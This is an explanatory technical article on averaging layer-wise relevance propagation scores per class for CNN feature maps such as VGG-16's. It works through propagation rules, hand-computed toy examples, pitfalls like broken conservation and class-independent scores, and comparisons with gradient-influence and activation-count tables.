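# Class-average relevance of CNN feature maps as evidence of what drives each class decision

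## Feature maps, class scores and relevance

Class-average relevance measures how much each internal feature of an image-classifying convolutional neural network (CNN) contributes, on average, to the network's output for each class. The results form a table with one row per class and one column per feature. Aketi, Panda and Roy (2020), in *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors*, call this table the relevance-score matrix. They give the example of a feature that represents whiskers, which should matter to classes like cat and dog but not to truck or airplane. Relevance is only one of at least three things that "how much a feature matters" can mean, so reading the table takes some care.

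### From pixels to class scores

A CNN receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across these grids. Each filter is a block of weights learned in training. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and stores the sum. Most CNNs then set negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

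A feature map, or channel, is the grid of numbers that one filter produces for one image. Large values mark the places where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's feature maps as input, so its filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Early feature maps tend to respond to edges and textures, and late ones to things like fur or round buttons.

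VGG-16 is a typical CNN and is often used to test relevance methods. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) developed it at Oxford for the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. These sixteen layers are the ones with weights. All the convolutional filters cover 3 by 3 positions. After each block of convolutional layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 square, which halves the height and width of the feature maps.

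| Block | Convolutional layers | Feature maps per layer | Size of each feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 |

That makes 4,224 feature maps, 3,072 of them in the last six convolutional layers. The late maps are small, but each of their values depends on a large part of the image. In the last convolutional layer, a single value depends on a patch 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

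The fully connected layers turn the final feature maps into 1,000 class scores, or logits, one per class. Finally, the softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Each probability therefore depends on every score. Suppose a network had only two classes and gave "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3. The probability of "cat" would be 88 per cent. If the dog score fell to 1, the probability of "cat" would rise to 98 per cent, although the cat score had not changed. The class score is therefore better than the probability for explaining what supports "cat" itself, and relevance methods usually start from the score.

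### Activation, gradient and relevance

One can put three questions about a feature map and a class score. How strongly did the map respond to this image? How would the score change if the response changed slightly? And how much of the score did the map supply? The answers are the map's activation, its gradient and its relevance. A made-up score of 10 that simply adds up weighted inputs from four feature maps, each reduced to a single number, is enough to pull the three apart:

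| Feature map | Activation | Gradient (change in score per unit of activation) | Amount supplied to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Map A responds most strongly, the class score is most sensitive to map B, and map C contributes most of the score. Map D lowers the score.

Activation is the easiest of the three to measure, but it can mislead about how the network uses a filter. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, studied four filters in a late layer of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, the filters' activations look much alike, but their relevance differs. The two filters for round buttons count in favour of "remote control", the filter for keyboard-style keys counts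 against it, and the fourth gets no relevance. When the picture shows a laptop and the explained class is "laptop", the signs nearly reverse. If the researchers had looked only at activation, they might have merged the four filters as duplicates.

The gradient measures something different from relevance. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that, for a network that detects cars, the gradient indicates what would make an image more or less of a car, while relevance indicates what makes it a car. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the gradient is also in different units, output per unit of input, whereas relevance is in units of output. It gives the function sin(*x*) + cos(*y*) at *x* = *y* = 0 as an example in which the two disagree completely. The output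 is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine. Yet a small change in *y* leaves the output almost unchanged, while a small change in *x* changes it by about the same amount.

Something similar happens in networks whenever a response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input and one ReLU. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so by that measure the input is irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 without it. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) still separates methods that measure local sensitivity from those that split a prediction into additive contributions.

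The gradient is still a good measure for someone who wants to know what would change a decision. Relevance is the natural choice for finding what a class score is made of, but most ways of computing it have their own blind spot, since they give nothing to a feature whose value is zero, even where the zero matters. In a sum of cosines, again with every feature at zero, each term adds 1 to the score, yet these methods would give none of the features any relevance.

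*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* also tested how relevance rules treat zero inputs, using a CNN that judged whether square or circular frames covered more of an image. The experimenters subtracted 1 from every pixel, which turned the frames into zeros, and adjusted the first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. Most of the rules they tried then assigned no relevance to the bodies of the frames. This matters for feature maps because ReLU produces many zeros. If a network recognises a truck partly by the absence of fur, the inactive fur map will normally receive no relevance.

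### Dividing a score backward through the network

In the four-map example, multiplication was enough to find how much each map supplied. A class score in VGG-16 comes from up to sixteen layers with ReLU and pooling between them, so there is no single obvious way to calculate how much a feature map in the eighth layer supplied. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for calculating this. It divides the class score among the units of the layer just below, according to how much each contributed. Each of those units then divides its share among the units that fed it, and so on down to the pixels. A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them. The total is meant to stay the same at every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which is conserved when it divides at a junction in a circuit.

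*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Keeping the total relevance constant does not ensure that it is divided among the inputs in a meaningful way. In the paper's counterexample, a simple classifier's output is divided according to the size of each input's contribution, ignoring its sign. The shares add up correctly, but every input appears to support the decision, including those that counted against it.

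This worry is practical as well as theoretical. In the test with square and circular frames, the right answer is known because pixels in square frames push toward one class and those in circular frames push toward the other. One popular LRP rule, a setting of the αβ rule that considers only positive contributions, gave all the frames the same sign, and its scores correlated with the right answer at only about 0.1 to 0.2 in the examples shown. A mixture of that rule and another reached 0.8 to 0.9 on the same images and the same network. A relevance score, such as that of feature map 274, therefore always depends on the rule used and can't simply be looked up in the network.

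### The neglected by-product

In 2015, Bach and colleagues set out to make heatmaps showing which pixels in each image counted for or against its classification, so that a human expert could check whether the classifier had relied on something sensible. To get from the class score to the pixels, the backward pass goes through every layer in between and assigns a relevance score to each unit. *Analyzing Classifiers*, from December of that year, already describes LRP as giving values for intermediate representations as well as for inputs.

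Achtibat and colleagues write that, with a few exceptions, earlier researchers had ignored the relevance values of units inside a network, which they call a "by-product". They explain that people can understand a picture, but the units inside a network are hard to interpret, and people learn little from knowing that a feature they can't decipher was important.

Most of the exceptions used the scores in ways that did not require knowing what the features meant. Aketi, Panda and Roy trained their add-on classifiers on the most relevant feature maps of each class to catch the network's mistakes. Aketi and Raghunathan (2020), in *Gradual Channel Pruning while Training using Feature Relevance Scores*, used a similar table to decide which feature maps to delete to make a network smaller. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes a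 tool that takes in the relevance of whole internal layers as "internal heatmaps". The heatmap for one convolutional layer of AlexNet, a CNN older than VGG-16, has an entry for each of the 169 grid positions in each of 256 feature maps.

### Why one image is not enough

Combining the scores at all positions of a feature map gives one number for that map, for one image and one explained class. This number depends heavily on the image, so it should not be read as a fact about the class alone. For example, a feature map that responds to whiskers would contribute little or nothing to the cat score when the cat is seen from behind, but might contribute a lot in a close-up of its face.

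Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that a VGG-16 had classified as a safe and found that part of the support came from a watermark across the middle of the picture. The most relevant filters there were several that respond to white strokes, as in written characters. This image alone could not show whether the network uses lettering to recognise safes in general or had only picked up some here. To find out, the researchers had to search the dataset for other images on which the same filters were relevant. They found similar watermarks in several classes, including "safe", "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", and the network was using them.

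Montavon and colleagues distinguish *explaining* a decision from *interpreting* a class. An explanation identifies which features of a given example contributed to the decision, while an interpretation puts the abstract concept the network has learned into terms a person can understand. LRP produces explanations. Averaging them over all the training images of a class is an attempt to draw a conclusion about the class. Averaging should mostly remove the effect of what is peculiar to one photograph, while a feature map that repeatedly contributes to the class score should keep a high relevance. ImageNet provides a large sample for this average, with about 1,300 training images per class.

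### Localised and distributed representations

We can use these averages to study how a network spreads its classes over its feature maps. A class has a localised representation if a few feature maps supply most of its score. For example, three of the 512 maps in a layer might supply nine-tenths of the "airplane" score and almost nothing to any other class. The extreme version of this idea in neuroscience is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

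A class has a distributed representation if many feature maps contribute to its score and each of them also contributes to the scores of other classes. For example, the "cat" score might come from two hundred maps, each supplying no more than one or two per cent, and the fur and whisker maps might also contribute to the "dog" score.

The watermark filters are closer to a distributed representation. Filter 361, for example, helped the network recognise lettering in pictures of safes and whistles, as well as puma whiskers and spider-web threads. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that these had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, because other features were enough.

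One part of the definition of "distributed" can hold without the other. For example, a class could depend on only five feature maps, all of which also serve a dozen other classes. Aketi's whisker map is shared between cat and dog, but that doesn't show how many other maps "cat" depends on. In the relevance-score matrix, the row for a class shows how many maps it depends on, and the column for a map shows how many classes it serves.

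## How the average relevance of each feature map is computed

Aketi and colleagues compute the relevance-score matrix from a trained network and its labelled training images. They pick a convolutional layer, run LRP on every image from the class scores back to that layer, and average the results for each class. Each layer has its own matrix. For the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the matrix would have 1,000 rows and 512 columns.

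### From one image to one row

A forward pass first computes the activation of every unit. The backward pass then starts at the class scores, where Aketi and colleagues assign a relevance of 1 to the image's true class and 0 to every other class. Bach and colleagues started from the class score itself. Starting from 1 makes relevance a share of the score instead of an amount, so a photograph with a cat score of 20 counts no more toward the averages for the cat class than one with a score of 5.

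From there, relevance moves down one layer at a time by the αβ rule. Let *R<sub>j</sub>* be the relevance of a unit *j*, *x<sub>i</sub>* the activation of a unit *i* in the layer below, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* the weight connecting them. The product *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>* is what unit *i* contributes to unit *j*. In the form given by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, the rule is:

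$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The raised plus keeps positive contributions and turns the rest into zeros, and the raised minus does the reverse. The first fraction is therefore unit *i*'s share of everything that pushed unit *j* up, and the second is its share of everything that pushed unit *j* down. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so unit *j* passes on α − β times its own relevance, which is why α − β has to equal 1. Aketi and colleagues use α = 2 and β = 1. A unit with a relevance of 1 then gives 2 to the inputs that raised it and −1 to those that lowered it. (Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so in their notation the same setting is α = 2, β = −1.)

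Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves only the positive part. When activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, this is the z+ rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{s_j}\, R_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the total of all the positive contributions to unit *j*.

When the backward pass reaches the chosen layer, every position of every feature map has a relevance. Averaging over the positions gives one number per map. The algorithm adds this list of numbers to the row for the image's true class and, after the last image, divides each row by the number of images in that class. The entry for class *c* and feature map *f* is:

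$$M(c,f) = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{n:\,y_n = c} \; \frac{1}{|f|} \sum_{p \in f} R_p(x_n)$$

Here *N<sub>c</sub>* is the number of training images of class *c*, *y<sub>n</sub>* is the true class of image *x<sub>n</sub>*, |*f*| is the number of positions in the map, and *R<sub>p</sub>* is the relevance at position *p*.

### Cats, dogs and trucks

A made-up network, small enough to work through by hand, has three feature maps. Each map is already pooled to a single number, so there are no positions to average over. Each class score is a weighted sum of the three numbers, with weights (2, 1, −1) for cat, (1, 2, −1) for dog and (−1, 0, 3) for truck. Each class has two training images.

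| Image | Activations | Contributions to the true class's score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 4, 1, −1 | 1.6, 0.4, −1 |
| Cat 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 2, −1 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Dog 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 4, −1 | 0.4, 1.6, −1 |
| Dog 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 6, −1 | 0.5, 1.5, −1 |
| Truck 1 | 1, 1, 3 | −1, 0, 9 | −1, 0, 2 |
| Truck 2 | 1, 0, 2 | −1, 0, 6 | −1, 0, 2 |

In the first cat image, the positive contributions are 4 from map 1 and 1 from map 2, so map 1 receives 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 and map 2 receives 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. Map 3 is the only one that lowers the score, so it receives the whole −1. The three values add up to 1, the amount the backward pass started with. Averaging the two cat images gives the cat row, (1.55, 0.45, −1). The dog row is (0.45, 1.55, −1) and the truck row is (−1, 0, 2).

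With these settings, the inputs that lower a unit always share a total relevance of −1, however little they lower it. In the first truck image, map 3 adds 9 to the score and map 1 subtracts 1, but their relevances are 2 and −1. The −1 in the truck row therefore shows that map 1 is the only map counting against "truck", not that it counts heavily.

Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 because these values give sharp, nice-looking heatmaps, work for many networks, and show contradicting evidence as negative relevance. The first of these is a reason about pictures, and none of them shows that two to one is the right proportion for a table. Other rules give the same six images different rows:

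| Rule | Cat row | Truck row |
|---|---|---|
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 1.55, 0.45, −1 | −1, 0, 2 |
| z+ | 0.775, 0.225, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Contribution divided by the total | 0.93, 0.27, −0.20 | −0.16, 0, 1.16 |

The last of these is the most basic LRP rule. It keeps negative evidence in proportion, but it becomes unstable when the positive and negative contributions add up to nearly zero. A common variant, the ε rule, adds a small constant to their sum to prevent this.

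Researchers now mix the rules. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual combination: the ε or basic rule in the fully connected layers, the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, and near the pixels a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly over a unit's inputs. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) follows the same pattern to compute the relevance of feature maps in VGG-16, with z+ as the convolutional rule. For the matrix of a late convolutional layer, the rule in the fully connected layers matters most, since the backward pass stops long before it reaches the pixels.

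### Comparing a class with the average class

Map 2 has a relevance of 0.45 for cat, so it supports "cat". It supports "dog" much more, and its average over the three classes is 0.67. Subtracting this column average gives the centred relevance, −0.22: map 2 supports cat, but less than it supports the average class. Doing the same for every column gives:

| Class | Relevance of maps 1, 2 and 3 | Centred relevance |
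|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.55, 0.45, −1 | 1.22, −0.22, −1 |
| Dog | 0.45, 1.55, −1 | 0.12, 0.88, −1 |
| Truck | −1, 0, 2 | −1.33, −0.67, 2 |
| Average | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Centring is useful in a real network because some feature maps may contribute to almost every class. Without centring, these maps would rank near the top of every row, even though they don't help to tell one class from another.

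Centring changes what the signs mean, however. Map 2 has a weight of zero for truck and can't affect the truck score, yet its centred relevance there is −0.67. A negative centred value therefore isn't evidence against a class. Centred values also depend on which other classes are in the table. If we dropped the truck row, the column averages would become 1, 1 and −1, and the centred cat row would become (0.55, −0.55, 0). Map 3 would then seem irrelevant to cats, because it lowers the cat and dog scores equally.

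### When the shares do not add up

In all six images, some maps raised the true class's score and others lowered it. Suppose instead that a cat image has the activations (1, 2, 0), which contribute 2, 2 and 0 to the cat score. No map lowers the score, but the positive part of the αβ rule still distributes a total relevance of 2, so maps 1 and 2 get 1 each. The negative part would be zero divided by zero. If a program skips it, the −1 is never added, and the total stays at 2, although the backward pass started with 1.

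Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the αβ rule conserves relevance only if every unit has both positive and negative inputs, an assumption that earlier work left implicit. In their small example, an output of 6 becomes a total of 18 at the inputs. One hidden unit, whose three inputs are all positive, has a relevance of 12 but passes on 24. They fix this by using the z+ rule wherever a unit has no negative input. The hidden unit then passes on 6, 3 and 3, and the inputs total 6 again. Conservation also fails at a unit with only negative inputs, which passes on −1 for every 1 it receives.

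This changes the averages too. If the image with activations (1, 2, 0) were added to the other two cat images, the cat row would be (1.37, 0.63, −0.67), which adds up to 1.33. With the remedy, the new image contributes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the row becomes (1.20, 0.47, −0.67), which adds up to 1. Without the remedy, images with little evidence against the class get extra weight in the average. In a deep network, the doubling can happen at several successive layers. The pseudocode of Aketi and colleagues has no fallback for these units, so anyone who reuses it should check that the relevance in each layer still adds up to 1.

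Biases also affect how much relevance the feature maps receive in total. Bach and colleagues include biases in the denominators, so a bias absorbs part of the relevance, while Aketi and colleagues leave them out and the feature maps share all of it. When Gibaru and Nyiri counted biases as inputs in a VGG-16 and explained 200 photographs, the biases absorbed an average of 32 per cent of the class score under the αβ rule with their remedy, and 16 per cent under z+. These figures cover all layers down to the pixels, so the loss before a late convolutional layer would be smaller.

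### Choices that change the table

Aketi and colleagues explain the true class of every training image, even when the network misclassifies it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also explain the true class whatever the network predicts, while Gibaru and Nyiri explain the predicted class. Suppose a cat photograph has activations (1, 2, 1), a cat score of 3 and a dog score of 4, so the network classifies it as a dog. Explaining the true class adds (1, 1, −1) to the cat row, while explaining the predicted class adds (0.4, 1.6, −1) to the dog row. One could also leave the image out of the average.

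The true class is the right choice for finding what supports the correct answer, even when that support is too weak to produce it. The predicted class is more natural for finding what drives the network's decisions, because an image wrongly classified as "dog" still involves a decision for "dog". Using only correctly classified images shows how the network recognises a class when it succeeds. Aketi and colleagues observed that misclassified images have less consistent internal representations than correctly classified ones, so including them probably makes the rows less distinct.

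The averages can be computed from training images or held-out images. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on the images they learned from, so a table built from training images includes fewer misclassified images. On test images, the same experiments found error rates of about 8 per cent for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 43 per cent for another network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But a table built from training images may also include features that the network uses only because it has partly memorised those images. Training images are fine for choosing the inputs of an add-on classifier, which was the original purpose, but held-out images are better evidence of how the network will classify new photographs.

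Aketi and colleagues take the mean of a map's relevance over its positions. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, an October 2026 study of a CNN that processes genetic sequences, uses the sum instead. Suppose map 1 in the first cat image were a 2 by 2 grid with the values 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average to 2. Dividing its relevance of 1.6 in proportion to these values gives 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, which have a sum of 1.6 and a mean of 0.4.

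Summing relevance over a map's positions gives the same ranking within a layer as taking the mean, since all the maps are the same size, but the choice can reverse the ranking between layers. Suppose the relevance in every layer of VGG-16 adds up to 1. The first block has 64 maps per layer, each with 50,176 positions, and the last has 512 maps per layer, each with 196 positions. The average map in the first block then scores eight times as high as the average map in the last if relevance is summed, but only 1/32 as high if the mean is used. The sum is better for comparing layers when the aim is to measure how much each map contributed to the class score.

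To find the relevant maps for a class, Aketi and colleagues sort its row from highest to lowest, signs included. For cat, the two highest are maps 1 and 2. If the row were sorted by absolute value, map 3 would come second, as the strongest evidence against "cat". Sorting with signs is right for listing what supports a class, but it puts strong evidence against the class below maps that have no effect. Removing the signs before averaging can also give a different result from removing them afterward. A map that scores 1 on half the images and −1 on the other half has a signed average of 0, but its average is 1 if the signs are removed first.

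Aketi and colleagues keep the top *k* maps for each class. They tried successive powers of 2 for *k* and chose 64 per layer for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, because it gave the best balance between detecting the network's errors and avoiding false alarms. Since 64 was chosen to suit their error detector, it doesn't show that each class depends on 64 maps. A fixed *k* also gives every class the same number of maps, however concentrated or spread out its relevance is.

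A threshold lets the number of maps vary. Gibaru and Nyiri counted how many of the 512 maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer were needed to carry half of the relevance coming from the head of a cat or dog. With the z+ rule, the median over 200 photographs was 24. This kind of threshold is simplest with z+ because all the shares are positive. With the αβ rule, the positive shares can add up to more than 1, so "half of the relevance" needs a more careful definition.

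### The cost, and one score per map

The calculation takes much less computation than training. It needs one forward and one backward pass per image, because each image has only one explained class. Aketi and Raghunathan counted the arithmetic operations and found 1.29 times as many as in one training epoch (one round of training on the whole dataset) for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 1.67 times as many for the deepest network they tried. On a single graphics card, the calculation took two to eight minutes for the CIFAR-10 networks.

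For ImageNet, they used a random sample of about 80,000 training images, roughly 80 per class, instead of the full set of more than a million. This took about 20 minutes with ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, but the smaller sample makes the averages noisier. The ratio they report for ImageNet is 1.36, similar to the others, so it presumably compares equal numbers of images.

Aketi and Raghunathan wanted to delete feature maps that no class needs, so they had to reduce each column of the matrix to a single score. They take a weighted average over the classes. The weight of a class is the highest accuracy of any class divided by its own accuracy, so classes that the network recognises poorly count for more:

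$$S(f) = \frac{\sum_c v_c\, M(c,f)}{\sum_c v_c}, \qquad v_c = \frac{\max_{c'} \mathrm{acc}_{c'}}{\mathrm{acc}_c}$$

For one network, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, all classes had equal weight, so the score is the column average, which is also the number that centring subtracts.

In the cat, dog and truck network, this could remove the only map that supports "truck". Suppose the network's accuracy is 90 per cent on cats and trucks and 60 per cent on dogs, so the weights are 1 for cats and trucks and 1.5 for dogs. The three maps then score 0.35, 0.79 and −0.14. Map 3 would be removed first because its −1s for cat and dog outweigh its 2 for truck. Without it, the first truck image would have a truck score of −1 and a cat score of 3.

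With equal weights, map 3 would score 0 and still come last. A map that is essential to one class and counts against several others can therefore look useless overall. Taking the highest value in each column instead of the average would prevent this. Because the average can hide a map's importance to one class, these single scores are poor evidence about any particular class.

### Averaging gradients instead

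Relevance is not the only score that one can average by class. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average gradients. Their measure, influence, depends on three choices: a layer, a quantity to explain and a distribution of images. If *z<sub>f</sub>* is the activation of a unit *f* in the layer, *g* is the quantity to explain as a function of the layer's activations, and *P* is the distribution, the influence of the unit is the average gradient:

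$$\chi_f = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_f}\; P(x)\, dx$$

The distribution can be a single image, all the images of one class, or the whole dataset. Using one class's images gives a row comparable to a row of the relevance-score matrix.

In the small network, the gradients of the cat score are its weights, so the influence row for cat is (2, 1, −1) for any set of images. Leino and colleagues require this result, since one of their axioms says that the influence of an input in a linear model is its coefficient. With two further axioms, about which images count and how their influences combine, they prove that the average gradient is the only measure that satisfies all three. But anyone asking how much each map contributed to the score would reject the first axiom, and with it the proof's conclusion, because a coefficient leaves out the map's activation.

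Other researchers had objected that influences do not add up to the change in the output. Leino and colleagues reply that a measure of sensitivity need not do so, and they suspect that measures with and without this property are both useful.

Relevance can also be computed for the difference between two class scores. Leino and colleagues asked which feature map in a middle layer of a VGG-16 contributed most to the score for "sports car" over "convertible". In most of the images, the map highlighted the top of the car, which is where the two differ. This method resembles centred relevance but gives a cleaner comparison, because it scores both classes on the same images, while centring subtracts averages that come from different images. In the small network, the gradient of the cat score minus the dog score is (1, −1, 0). The third entry is zero because map 3 affects both scores equally.

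Their experiments are some of the best evidence that class averages can apply to individual images. They switched off units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential, and measured how fast the output for the predicted class fell. They ranked the units both separately for each image and once for the whole class by average influence. The output fell almost as fast with the class ranking as with the individual ones. When they ranked pixels instead, the class ranking did much worse, as one would expect, because a cat's ears are not in the same place in every photograph. The test covered five randomly chosen ImageNet classes and used gradients in a fully connected layer, so it supports the general idea of averaging internal scores more than it supports the αβ rule.

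### Averaging activations instead

In a second test, Leino and colleagues kept only the units with the most positive and most negative influence for a class, switched off the rest of the layer, and checked how well the reduced network recognised that class. For comparison, they chose units by their average activation. The figures are the share of each class's images that each network recognised:

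| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of these networks labelled an image of another class as the target class. Leino and colleagues tried many numbers of units and report the best result, which makes both selection methods look better than they are, but selecting units by influence clearly worked better than selecting them by activation. As few as 1 per cent of the units were enough to match the full network when selected by influence, compared with at least half when selected by activation.

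The best-known table of class activations is part of Summit, a visualisation system that Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built to show what InceptionV1, a CNN with 1,000 ImageNet classes, detects in each class. The table has the same layout as the relevance-score matrix, but its entries are counts. For each of 1.2 million images, Summit takes the highest activation in each feature map and divides it by the total for all the maps in the layer. It then lists the maps from the largest share down until their combined share passes 3 per cent. Each entry in the table is the number of images of the class in which the map was listed.

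Hohman and colleagues use the highest activation rather than the mean because they want to know how strongly a feature is present, and a mean can hide a strong response in a small part of the image. They note that a sum would be closer to counting how many places contain a dog's ear. Summing relevance over positions likewise favours features that cover a large area, such as fur. Hohman and colleagues also considered listing a fixed number of maps per image, but preferred the 3 per cent rule because a fixed number adds unimportant maps when one map dominates and leaves out important ones when many respond about equally.

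Summit's table needs only forward passes and gives a useful overview. Hohman and colleagues compare its rows to find classes that the network represents similarly. They also noticed that in one late layer "strawberry" has a few large entries, while "drum" has many smaller ones. But the counts can't show whether a feature raises or lowers a class's score. In the small network, the average activations for cat are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Map 3 responds to every cat image but lowers the cat score, which these averages don't show. The 3 per cent rule would record only map 1, which is correct but incomplete.

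Hohman and colleagues use Summit to show that a "hands holding fish" feature is prominent in images of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera. They conclude that the network's prediction depends on this feature, which may well be true. Summit also measures how strongly feature maps feed into one another from layer to layer, which is some evidence that the network uses the feature. But these measurements stop at the last convolutional block, so they don't cover the feature's effect on the class score.

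Summit uses the class only to choose the images. The relevance-score matrix also uses it to choose the output where the backward pass starts, which should tie each row to a decision. But the choice of output may add little when the αβ rule is applied throughout a network, since Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the heatmap is then nearly the same whichever class is being explained.

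## Whether the scores depend on the class being explained

Each row of the relevance-score matrix explains the score for one class and averages over photographs of that class, so two rows differ in both the score explained and the photographs used. A feature map may therefore score high for cat and low for truck because of the class scores or just because of the photographs. A fur map responds to cats and not to trucks, so it would receive more relevance in the cat row even if the propagation rule gave the same result for a photograph whichever class was being explained.

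### Separating the class from the images

The small network with three feature maps and the classes cat, dog and truck shows how misleading this can be. Suppose we replaced relevance with each map's share of the total activation, which has nothing to do with the class scores. The averages over the same six images would be:

| Images | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
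| Dog | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Truck | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The calculation behind this matrix never used a class score, yet the result looks like a sensible set of relevance scores, with a different feature map scoring highest in each row. Centring the columns would not reveal the problem.

The remedy is to explain every image for every class and compare the results on the same images. With the αβ rule at α = 2 and β = 1, part of that comparison looks like this:

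| Images | Explained class | Relevance of maps 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.55, 0.45, −1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.93, 1.07, −1 |
| Dog | Dog | 0.45, 1.55, −1 |

The relevance of map 1 falls by 1.10 from the cat row of the matrix to the dog row. Changing only the explained class accounts for 0.62 of this drop, and changing the photographs accounts for the other 0.48. So the rows do depend on the class in this network, though less than the matrix alone suggests. But this network has only one layer of weights between the feature maps and the class scores, while in VGG-16 there can be as many as fifteen.

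Computing the scores for every ImageNet class takes 1,000 backward passes per image instead of one. A few alternative classes per image would be enough to find out whether the scores depend on the class being explained.

### How a backward pass can lose the class

A backward pass is a chain of matrix multiplications. Each layer's shares form a matrix *Z*, with one column per upper unit and one row per lower unit. The relevance at layer *l* of a network with *L* layers is then:

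$$R^{(l)} = Z_l\, Z_{l+1} \cdots Z_{L-1}\, R^{(L)}$$

The shares depend on the image and the network's weights but not on the explained class, so the class affects the scores only through the starting vector *R*<sup>(*L*)</sup>, which has a 1 in that class's entry. The class therefore affects the scores at layer *l* only if the product of the matrices maps different starting vectors to different scores.

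Under the z+ rule, no share is negative. Suppose there are two classes, each layer has two units, and the shares in every layer are:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column of the next table gives the cosine similarity between the two relevance vectors. This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Layers passed | Explaining class A | Explaining class B | Difference per entry | Cosine similarity |
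|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 0.008 | 0.9999 |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two classes' relevance scores to a fifth of its previous size, because every lower unit receives relevance from both upper units. As layers are added, every entry of the matrix product approaches 0.5, so its two columns converge and both classes get nearly the same explanation.

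A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank 1. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that long products of non-negative matrices generally end up in this form:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar{c}\,\gamma^{\top}$$

Multiplying this by any starting vector gives a multiple of the column *c̄*. The choice of class can change the size of the result, and sometimes its sign, but not each unit's share of the relevance.

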